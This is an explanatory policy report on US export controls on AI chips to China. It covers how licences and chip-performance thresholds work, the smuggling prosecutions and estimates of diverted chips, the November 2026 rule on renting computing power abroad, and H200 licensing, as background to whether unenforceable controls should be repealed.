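# Whether to repeal AI chip export controls that cannot be enforced, and how the controls affect the US–China race

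## What the controls restrict and what repeal would mean

Since October 2022 the United States has required companies to get a government licence before selling the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export rules, administers the requirement. BIS justified it in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) by citing China's use of advanced computing for nuclear and missile design, military planning and mass surveillance.

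Many restricted chips have reached Chinese users anyway. Smugglers have carried some into China, Chinese companies have rented others in foreign data centres, and the US government has licensed some sales. Some people therefore argue for repeal, which would end the licence requirement for AI chips sold to China.

They argue that a control can antagonise a rival from the day a government announces it, whether or not anyone obeys it, but that its benefit comes only from the computing power it keeps from the rival. In a hypothetical example, a perfectly enforced control would bring the United States 100 units of benefit, while the hostility and lost sales it causes would do 40 units of harm. The control would still be worth having if it stopped half the chips (50 against 40), but not if it stopped only a third (about 33 against 40).

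People disagree about every number in that sum: how many chips leak through, how much the missing computing power matters, and how strongly China reacts. They also disagree about whether repeal would win back the 40, since China might go on building its own chips and distrusting Washington anyway. Seizures and blacklistings may well anger Beijing more than a neglected rule does. If so, enforcing the control harder would increase both its benefit and its harm.

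### Chips, licences and the reach of US law

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), processors first built to draw images for games. AI work consists mainly of multiplying large grids of numbers (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, 2026), and a GPU does many of these multiplications at once. Developers need the chips both to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers using a huge body of data, and to run the finished model for users. Nvidia, a California company, dominates the market.

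An export licence is BIS's permission for a particular sale. The exporter tells BIS what it wants to ship and to whom, and BIS and other agencies approve the application, refuse it or attach conditions. The decision depends largely on the standard of review. Under a "presumption of denial", an applicant should expect a refusal. Under a "presumption of approval", which applies to some destinations, it should expect a licence. Under "case-by-case review", officials weigh the facts of each sale. By changing the standard, BIS can move a licence requirement closer to a ban or to a formality without repealing the requirement.

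The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also move quickly. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its authority, exempts export rules from the usual duty to publish a proposal and wait for comments. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relied on that exemption to ease the review standard for some chips on the day it was published. BIS could presumably end the licence requirement the same way, unless Congress wrote the requirement into law first.

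Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but factories in Taiwan make the most advanced ones, which can be shipped to a buyer in Asia without entering US territory. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates these chips through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods that foreign factories make with US technology, software or equipment. Under BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, an item must fall within both a "product scope" (roughly, it is a listed kind of chip and US technology went into making it) and a "destination scope" (it is going somewhere the rule covers). An item that meets both tests is subject to US export rules as if it had been shipped from the United States.

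Advanced chip factories everywhere depend on US software and equipment, so the product test covers nearly every leading AI chip made outside China. The destination test is also broad. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that BIS kept the test's worldwide scope in the latest revision. For example, the rule gives BIS jurisdiction over a server in Kuala Lumpur, but enforcing it still depends on someone finding out that the server has moved.

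### How the rules measure a chip

BIS decides which chips need a licence mainly by their total processing performance (TPP), which it can calculate for any design. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each value the chip handles.

Nvidia's H100, released in 2022 and still the common yardstick, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Its TPP is therefore

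1,979 × 8 = 15,832

or about 15,800. The threshold since the October 2023 revision is 4,800, so the H100 exceeds it more than three times over. (A further test, based on performance per unit of chip area, catches some chips that score lower.) The bit length is in the formula because chips can trade precision for speed. If the H100 works with 16-bit numbers instead, it gets through about half as many operations a second, and the score comes out almost the same.

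The November 2026 rule gives a rough check on this figure. It applies to data centres that supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, which equals about 750 H100s according to TechCrunch, as relayed in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That works out at about 16,000 TPP per H100.

Analysts usually add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. A chip with half the H100's processing speed counts as 0.5, so 10,000 of them count as 5,000. The same unit works for government quotas. For example, the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes one proposed limit as 50,000 H100-equivalents per country over two years.

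The unit is convenient but leaves out memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that processing speed at 16-bit precision has doubled every 1.43 years in Nvidia's data-centre chips, while memory bandwidth, the speed at which the chips can fetch data from memory, has taken more than three years to double. For tasks limited by memory bandwidth, a chip with a modest TPP can perform better than its score suggests. Nvidia's H200, for example, has the same TPP as the H100 but noticeably faster memory. When BIS relaxed its review of H200-class chips in January 2026, it limited both TPP, to below 21,000, and memory bandwidth, to below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

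### The rules from 2022 to 2026

- October 2022: BIS imposed the licence requirement on advanced chips, and on computers containing them, bound for China. It reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial. The same rule restricted the equipment that China would need to make such chips itself.
- October 2023: BIS tightened the thresholds, because Nvidia had been selling China chips engineered to fall just below the original ones, as Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* recounts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also widened the requirement to more countries from which chips might travel on to China, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate.
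- January 2025: In its last days the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing to the whole world. It put close allies in a favoured group, kept the ban on arms-embargoed countries such as China, and set quotas for most of the rest.
- May 2025: Days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule. It said that the requirements "would have stifled American innovation", according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*.
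- December 2025: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government, as ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) sets out. BIS wrote the change into its rules in January 2026.
- November 2026: BIS restricted exports to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and required licences for five more countries that it considers likely transit points. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule.

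In the spring of 2025, "repeal" had a different meaning: it referred to the Diffusion Rule. The option that the Carnegie Endowment called "repeal without replacement" would have freed sales to most of the world while leaving the restrictions on China in place, and that is more or less what happened for eighteen months. The licence requirement for China, which came from the 2022 and 2023 rules, survived.

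The law firm Pillsbury records that the government set the Diffusion Rule aside with a press release. The text stayed in the regulations, so companies had to guess which parts still applied. On Sunday 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that companies headquartered in China still needed licences for their operations abroad. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, noted that weekend releases are rare.

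### Unenforceable, under-enforced or relaxed

Nvidia chips reach China for different reasons, so the number of chips there isn't enough on its own to show that nobody can enforce the controls, though critics often draw that conclusion from it.

A rule is unenforceable if no plausible government effort would stop enough evasion to matter. A ban on copying a file that anyone can already download would be a clear example. Showing that chip controls are also unenforceable would require evidence that smuggling continues at a similar scale after the government has tried serious inspection, tracking and punishment.

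An under-enforced rule also leaks, but more inspectors, better tools or stiffer penalties would make it leak less. It looks the same as an unenforceable rule until someone tries to enforce it better. Chip tracking is a current example. Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built optional software that could indicate which country a chip is operating in, but the company has opposed a bill that would make such checks compulsory, Reuters reports. As long as the checks remain optional, the smuggling figures only show how much smuggling happens without compulsory checks.

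Relaxing the controls is the government's choice, so an H200 that Nvidia ships under licence to an approved Chinese buyer is not evidence about smuggling or policing. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that recent policy changes could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times, though a Chinese buyer benefits only when BIS approves the sale. The Diffusion Rule is the clearest example of a rule that the government chose not to apply. BIS says it has "never been enforced", so there is no way to tell from its record whether enforcement would have worked.

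Rented computing power is harder to classify. BIS had earlier advised that supplying computing capacity as a service fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user, as the law firm WilmerHale recalls in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). On that reading, Chinese companies that rented chips abroad were using a gap in the rule, and there was nothing to enforce. BIS now says the October 2023 rule covered these arrangements all along. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) openly mocks that claim, and Morrison Foerster calls the agency's assertions about past deployments contestable. Three years of renting were a very large enforcement failure if BIS is right, but lawful trade if its critics are. Chinese companies obtained the same computing power either way, but the two readings lead to quite different conclusions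 about whether controls can work.

### What repeal would remove, and the alternatives to it

From here on, "repeal" means ending the licence requirement for AI chips, and for computers containing them, when the buyer is in China. Nvidia could then sell Chinese companies its best products on ordinary commercial terms. The controls on chipmaking equipment, the other half of the October 2022 rule, would stay. Chinese buyers on the Entity List, a US blacklist of named foreign companies and institutions, would also remain restricted unless the government removed them from it. The licence requirements for transit countries and for data centres that serve Chinese companies would lose most of their purpose, because they exist to back up the restriction on China itself.

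The US rules list high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, in the same entry as the chips. But China wants it largely for making its own chips, which makes it more like chipmaking equipment. Anyone drafting a repeal would have to decide whether to treat it like the chips or like the equipment.

The government has three alternatives to repeal. It could relax the controls in part, by raising the threshold or approving more applications, and keep the power to refuse a sale or attach conditions to it. It could keep the present controls, which as of early December 2026 include a presumption of denial for the most advanced chips, case-by-case review for the H200 class, and the new limits on data centres. Or it could leave the rules roughly as they are and enforce them more strictly, with more investigators, heavier penalties or compulsory location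 checks. Congress could pass the Chip Security Act, which would require the location checks, as part of the annual defence bill this month, according to Reuters.

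## How many banned chips are smuggled into China

Smuggling is hidden, so every figure for the number of banned chips in China is an estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed one, about 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025. It says the true number could plausibly be less than half or more than twice that. The range is wide because the evidence consists of some criminal cases, one unresolved investigation and what journalists have learned from sellers in China.

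### How diversion works

The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* explains that Nvidia sells chips to companies that build them into servers, which they sell to data centres and cloud providers. A smuggler can buy these servers as an ordinary customer. Typically, a company in Southeast Asia, where US rules have been looser than for China, orders servers and declares that it will use them itself. It then repacks them and ships them to the real buyer in China. The manufacturer may see nothing wrong, because the purchase looks lawful.

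In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes two ways smugglers use companies to buy chips. Some set up shell companies that buy fairly small batches from resellers and send them on. Others set up a working cloud company that buys in bulk from server makers or the chip company and re-exports only some of the chips. The cloud company is presumably harder to catch, since an inspector who visits will find a real data centre full of chips.

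According to Epoch AI, anyone can legally sell the chips once they are in China, so sellers can advertise them and some buyers leave records. GZERO Media notes that public records show Chinese universities and research institutes acquiring restricted Nvidia chips as recently as November 2026.

### The Super Micro and Texas cases

The largest prosecution concerns servers made by Super Micro Computer, a California company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a Southeast Asian firm bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction, and that a logistics company then repacked servers in unmarked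 boxes and sent them to China.

Super Micro's compliance staff grew suspicious as the orders rose, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors say the defendants responded with false leases, a "friendly" auditor and thousands of dummy servers, which they laid out in a warehouse for inspectors to count. Before a visit by Commerce Department officials in December 2025, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies.

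Company-1 bought $2.5 billion worth of servers, a figure that news reports often mistakenly give as the value of the smuggled servers. The only amount that prosecutors expressly say went to China is about $510 million, over a few weeks in April and May 2025. They also allege that most of the servers Company-1 ordered for the defendants ended up there, which would put the total well over $1 billion if they are right.

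Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. The court had set Liaw's trial for 2 November. In mid-November, Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* still described the allegations as unproven. Prosecutors haven't charged Super Micro, which says the defendants deceived it. Sun's plea is strong evidence that there was a scheme, but it doesn't establish how many servers reached China or what Liaw knew.

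The Texas case is smaller, but the evidence for it is firmer. Alan Hao Hsu, who ran a shell company near Houston, pleaded guilty over a plan to send $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips to China and Hong Kong between October 2024 and May 2025. He bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina, using more than $50 million that prosecutors traced to China, and described them on shipping papers as items such as "adapter modules". KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) quotes the US attorney as saying that officers stopped about $100 million of chips from leaving, so the $160 million figure, too, is larger than the amount smuggled. Epoch AI counts only 1,776 chips from this case, which it takes from the plea deal as the number that reached China.

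### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, was Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Nobody has charged it with smuggling, and it denies wrongdoing. It is under suspicion mainly because its reported imports exceed the equipment found at its sites by about 50,000 chips. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia's inspectors catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000.

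Nvidia first said that all of Megaspeed's hardware was where it should be, then that it had identified "substantially" all of it. In autumn 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had "counted every one", according to The Business Times' *Jensen Huang says Nvidia chips were diverted to China, reversing denials*. If Huang's statement is correct, there may be no gap. But Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after visits to Megaspeed's data centres. Huang told senators that Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia's staff examine some boxes there (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

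The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*. Singapore is investigating whether Megaspeed made false declarations about its purchases. Officials from both countries inspected the company's premises in 2025 and questioned an executive, but Singapore found too little evidence to charge her, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. In late November 2026 the US government blacklisted Megaspeed, citing a "significant risk" of diversion, but it has published no evidence that diversion took place.

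Huang had a personal relationship with the same executive and did not report it to Nvidia's board or to the government. He denies giving her confidential information. The relationship gives outsiders less reason to rely on Nvidia's assurances about this customer.

### Nvidia's denials and Huang's testimony

Until recently Nvidia disputed that smuggling was happening. IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Changes Its Tune on China Chip Smuggling* quotes Huang telling reporters in May 2025, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." By then Singapore had charged three people with fraud over servers that the press linked to Nvidia chips, in a case involving $390 million of transactions. Huang also argued that the machines were too big to smuggle, since one of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes. But in August 2026 Taiwan charged several people with smuggling 74 servers into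 China, allegedly with forklifts and shipping containers.

In October 2026 an Nvidia spokesperson retreated slightly, saying that "government and media have found insignificant diversion". On 1 December Huang told House members under oath that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them. Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

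Huang blamed a supply chain too complicated for Nvidia to follow, and said the diversion happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He said Nvidia had never knowingly sold to a smuggler. He also said he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips, though Nvidia is still looking into it.

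Nvidia has a commercial reason to play down smuggling because Congress is considering tighter controls, so Huang's admission is more credible than his denials were. But he gave no numbers, and the court cases had already shown that some smuggling took place. The remaining dispute is whether the amount is "insignificant".

### How Epoch AI reached its estimate

A smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and then reach a user in China, so Epoch AI estimated the number smuggled in two ways. One estimate uses evidence of chips going missing outside China, and the other uses evidence of chips on sale inside it.

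For the missing chips, Epoch AI compiled the public smuggling allegations from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The allegations cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents, including about 141,000 from Super Micro and 111,000 from Megaspeed. Almost nine-tenths of the total therefore comes from the Super Micro case, which is still before the courts, and from Megaspeed, which nobody has charged. To allow for this, Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the Super Micro servers reached China, and that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips did. It then subtracts roughly another 20% for inaccurate reporting.

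The remaining step is to correct for smuggling that nobody has discovered. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of it has come to light. It ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain quantity and collects the results. But a rough version of the sum fits on one line. Taking the middle of the ranges for Super Micro (106,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed (56,000), and adding 30,000 for all the other cases:

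(106,000 + 56,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

The full simulation gives a median of 530,000. If only 10% of smuggling has been detected, the estimate rises to about 1.5 million, and if 80% has, it falls to about 190,000. These figures nearly match the ends of Epoch AI's range for this method, 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the detection rate accounts for most of the uncertainty.

The detection rate is the number with the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI drew on studies of other offences, which found that authorities catch about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can go back through years of invoices. That seems reasonable, but nobody has measured the rate for chips. Epoch AI also gives two different ranges for the rate, 10% to 80% in the main text and 10%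 to 60% in a footnote.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips sold inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles. Reporters for The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to stock the chips. Epoch AI used a range of 38 to 150 sellers for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025. Sales per seller are much less certain. Epoch AI assumed between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, with higher figures for the months in 2025 when one dealer reportedly sold nearly $400 million worth. It then scaled up the result to include companies that arrange their own smuggling without a dealer, which it put at about 18% of the trade. This method gives a median of 700,000 chips and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

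Epoch AI averaged the two sets of results, giving more weight to the estimate based on missing chips, to get 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging narrowed the range, perhaps by too much, because the two estimates could be wrong for the same reasons. Several cases appear in both, and both depend heavily on the same kind of press investigation.

Judging by Epoch AI's proportions, Chinese companies had acquired roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents by legal purchase or from domestic factories. Smuggled chips would then make up about a third of China's total on the median estimate, about a fifth at the low end, and more than half at the high end.

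### Earlier estimates

CNAS had made a similar estimate in June 2025, for 2024 alone. It simulated the two smuggling routes, shell companies and cloud companies, using press reports to set the number of fronts and the size of their orders. The median estimate was about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. As a check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data "likely unreliable".

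Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, later extended the CNAS figure to 2025. Epoch AI compares the three estimates in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets:

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were fully independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its model of Chinese sellers from CNAS. Epoch AI's numbers are higher mainly because it assumes a more powerful mix of chips. It assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, and it counts each of those as more than one H100.

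CNAS also estimated that smuggled chips made up about 10% of the computing power for training models that China acquired in 2024, far below Epoch AI's estimate of a third. But Epoch AI's figure covers all the computing power China had by the end of 2025, and smuggling seems to have grown a great deal by then.

### What the totals imply about the controls

Even Epoch AI's low estimate of 290,000 smuggled H100-equivalents seems significant. Chinese companies legally imported almost $18 billion of H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the controls, before Washington restricted sales in April 2025. Those imports equaled only about 220,000 H100s. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which Epoch AI's estimate leaves out, so smuggling is only part of the leakage.

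But to work out how many chips the controls stopped, we also need to know the number Chinese companies would have bought if the sales had been legal. Suppose smugglers delivered 660,000 H100-equivalents of the banned chips. If Chinese companies would have bought 1 million, the controls stopped only about a third. If they would have bought 3 million, the same amount of smuggling would mean the controls stopped more than three-quarters. In the earlier hypothetical, where a perfect control brings 100 units of benefit and causes 40 of harm, the control would be a mistake if demand were 1 million and well worth having if it were 3 million.

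Smugglers seem to have replaced only a minority of the chips Nvidia could have sold in China, though nobody knows the real demand. In 2025 Huang complained that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry". At the price in the Super Micro case, about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, $50 billion would buy about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, more than four times Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. The comparison is rough because Huang was arguing for access to the market and had reason to give a high figure, and because Chinese chipmakers would have won some of the sales.

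Smuggling can also rise because a control has become stricter. When Washington restricted the H20, Chinese buyers lost their main legal source of Nvidia chips, and the Financial Times reported that smugglers sold more than $1 billion of banned Nvidia chips over about the next three months. Epoch AI thinks such rule changes explain part of the growth in smuggling between 2024 and 2025. The controls would seem to have got worse in those months if judged only by the number of smuggled chips, but they were also blocking sales that had been legal in March.

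Huang called the controls "a failure" in May 2025, the same month he said there was no evidence of diversion. He was complaining that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% and that Chinese suppliers had taken the rest, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Trying to Best Serve Chinese Market Despite US Export Controls* (2025). On that account, the controls failed by keeping too many Nvidia chips out of China, which is nearly the opposite of failing to stop smuggling.

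## Rented and licensed computing power

Besides smuggling, Chinese companies had two ways to use restricted American chips. Many rented them in foreign data centres, which the US government did not clearly forbid until November 2026, and a few bought them under US licences. Neither is good evidence that officials can't enforce a ban, because the government had not clearly forbidden the rentals and had approved the purchases.

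### Renting chips abroad

Suppose a company in Shanghai wants 2,000 H100s to train a model. It could not lawfully import them, but until November 2026, as most companies read the rules, a data centre operator in Malaysia could buy them without a US licence and rent them out. The chips would stay in Malaysia, and engineers in Shanghai would send them data and instructions over the internet, then download the finished model.

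The October 2023 rule already required a licence for chips sent to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore couldn't buy H100s for its own data centre. But BIS did not expressly extend the phrase to renting time on someone else's chips (National Law Review, 2026). The official position for nearly twenty years had been that selling cloud computing power was not an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access*.

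CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlyTek, a blacklisted Chinese speech-recognition company, rented access through third parties to Nvidia's A100, the chip that preceded the H100. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for buyers who cannot legally import chips.

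Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. Customs officers record servers that cross a border, but they don't record rental contracts. The best evidence is indirect. The National Law Review notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular members of the top ten importers of advanced American AI chips, far above what the size of their economies would suggest, while demand inside China fell. Local and American companies used some of those chips, and smugglers carried others on to China, so the imports show only the most that operators in those countries could have rented to Chinese customers. Renting could plausibly match smuggling in scale, but there isn't enough public evidence to tell.

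Renting probably also displaced some smuggling, since a company that can use a chip in Malaysia under an apparently lawful contract has less reason to pay a smuggler. If so, closing the rental route will push some customers back to smugglers. Renting has one advantage for Washington because the chips stay outside China, where their owner can cut off the customer.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS's new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It covers data centres outside the United States that give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Companies from Macau, Russia, Iran and other arms-embargoed countries also count. A supplier that knows its chips are going to such a data centre needs a licence, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

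The limit equals the computing power of about 750 H100s, and newer chips use up the allowance faster, as the National Law Review's calculations show:

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Number needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The limit of 758 H100s is low. At roughly $18,000 per H100-equivalent, the price in the Super Micro case, that many chips would cost less than $14 million. The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import more than twice as much computing power each year without a licence.

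BIS adds together the chips in "linked data centres" (sites that share work over a network), so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between buildings. Unconnected data centres each have their own allowance, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators without any of them needing a licence, provided those operators had no other Chinese customers. Training one large model that way would be awkward because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but running a finished model for users would be much easier.

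Alongside the new limit, BIS now applies the October 2023 rule to any data centre whose main remote user, defined as one using more than 50% of the total computing power, is Chinese. An arrangement can exceed one threshold without exceeding the other. A Chinese company that rents 600 of the 1,000 H100s in a small data centre stays under the limit of 12 million TPP but exceeds 50%. If it rents 2,000 of the 10,000 in a large one, it uses a fifth of the computing power but more than twice the TPP limit.

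Suppliers have to find out who the data centre's customers are. BIS expects them to obtain the operator's customer checks, including checks on whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. This is meant to catch Chinese companies that rent through spin-offs. If the operator won't or can't provide the information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a violation unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. The checks also have to cover non-Chinese customers that train models for a Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

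If the operator imports chips for local customers and later rents them to Chinese customers above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence.

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries "higher than normal". When BIS reviews an application, it considers how well the country runs its own export controls and how far it cooperates with American investigators, according to another article in the National Law Review (2026). Holland & Knight also describe a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates that exempts certain preapproved companies.

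Some users escape these requirements:

- Companies headquartered in the United States can receive chips in the five countries without a licence if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. They still need one to rent computing power to Chinese customers above the limit.
- Data centres can supply Chinese companies with computing power used only for recommending products or content, such as the videos in a social media feed, if the exporter reports the arrangement. The exemption does not cover systems that generate new content.
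- Chips inside the United States have never been exported, so the rule doesn't reach a Chinese company that rents them there.

The last of these is a surprisingly large gap in a rule that BIS presented as closing off remote access. A Chinese company that loses access to the chips it rents in Malaysia could try to rent from an American data centre instead, though the operator might well refuse, given the political mood.

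Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies with "significant" computing power have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted by Morrison Foerster. Losing access to new chips would be a serious penalty for a data centre that has to replace them every few years. But WilmerHale note that BIS has not identified which existing prohibition these licences would lift, or defined "significant" for this purpose.

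### Whether earlier renting was already unlawful

BIS claims that some of the earlier renting broke the 2023 rule. It interprets the rule to mean that an exporter sent chips "for" a Chinese company if the company was behind the purchase or was going to use most of the data centre's computing power. Holland & Knight quote BIS as writing that the rule "is not, and has never been" limited to companies that take delivery of the chips. BIS advises companies that violated the rule to report themselves.

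The agency's own conduct makes this hard to accept in full. It had given the earlier advice about cloud computing, and WilmerHale points out that it had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit power over remote access, apparently because it thought the law needed to change. The House passed the bill in January 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026), but the Senate has not. An earlier version also passed the House and stalled in the Senate (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

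BIS's reading seems stronger if a Chinese company arranged the purchase and then took over nearly the whole data centre, because a judge could reasonably conclude that the exporter had sent the chips for that company. That conclusion would be much harder to reach if a cloud provider had bought chips for many customers, later rented some to a Chinese one, and relied on BIS's published advice.

The dispute also affects the new rule, because BIS wrote it without waiting for Congress. If a court decided that BIS has no power over renting, it could strike down the data centre limit, though the licence requirement for shipping chips to the five countries would probably survive. Passing the Remote Access Security Act would remove most of that risk, but IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

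Who wins the legal argument may not matter much for judging whether controls can work. Before November 2026, companies had good reason to think that BIS would tolerate renting. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, noted that even the May 2026 guidance let companies keep using controlled hardware they had bought without a licence. The amount of renting in those years therefore can't show how much a clear prohibition would stop.

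### Doubts about policing the new rule

The November rule depends heavily on what data centres tell their suppliers. A Chinese company can rent through a local firm with no visible Chinese owner, and the operator earns money by not asking too many questions. BIS has tried to change that incentive by treating an operator's silence as a warning sign. This should work against operators that refuse to answer, but the allegations in the Super Micro case suggest that it may not work against those that give false answers backed by convincing documents.

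The use of a chip is also harder to inspect than its location. An inspector can count the servers in a building, but she needs the operator's records to learn who is using them, and the customers may change the following week. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. That would help investigators find missing chips, but it wouldn't identify who uses the chips that are still there. Washington can also put pressure on governments. BIS has warned that it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or new licence requirements.

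The US government may also not be fully committed to the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale take this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about issuing it, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never seen a BIS rule written outside BIS. BIS now has to enforce a rule it seems to be distancing itself from. As of early December, the rule was less than three weeks old and the 90-day deadline was more than two months away, so nobody knows yet how well it will work.

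### Licences for the H200

The US government deliberately opened the licensing route on 15 January 2026, when it moved H200-class chips, including AMD's MI325X, to case-by-case review. Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips remain under a presumption of denial.

To qualify, an exporter has to certify several things about the American market. The chip must already be on sale there, exports to China must not delay any American customer's order, and they must not take up factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for Americans. There is also a cap on volume. The total computing power of a given chip sold to China may not exceed 50% of what the exporter has shipped of the same chip to customers for use in the United States:

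total sent to China ≤ 0.5 × total sent to US customers

If Nvidia had shipped 1 million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. The cap is based on all shipments to American customers since the chip's launch, so it can allow very large sales of an older chip even after those customers have moved on to newer ones.

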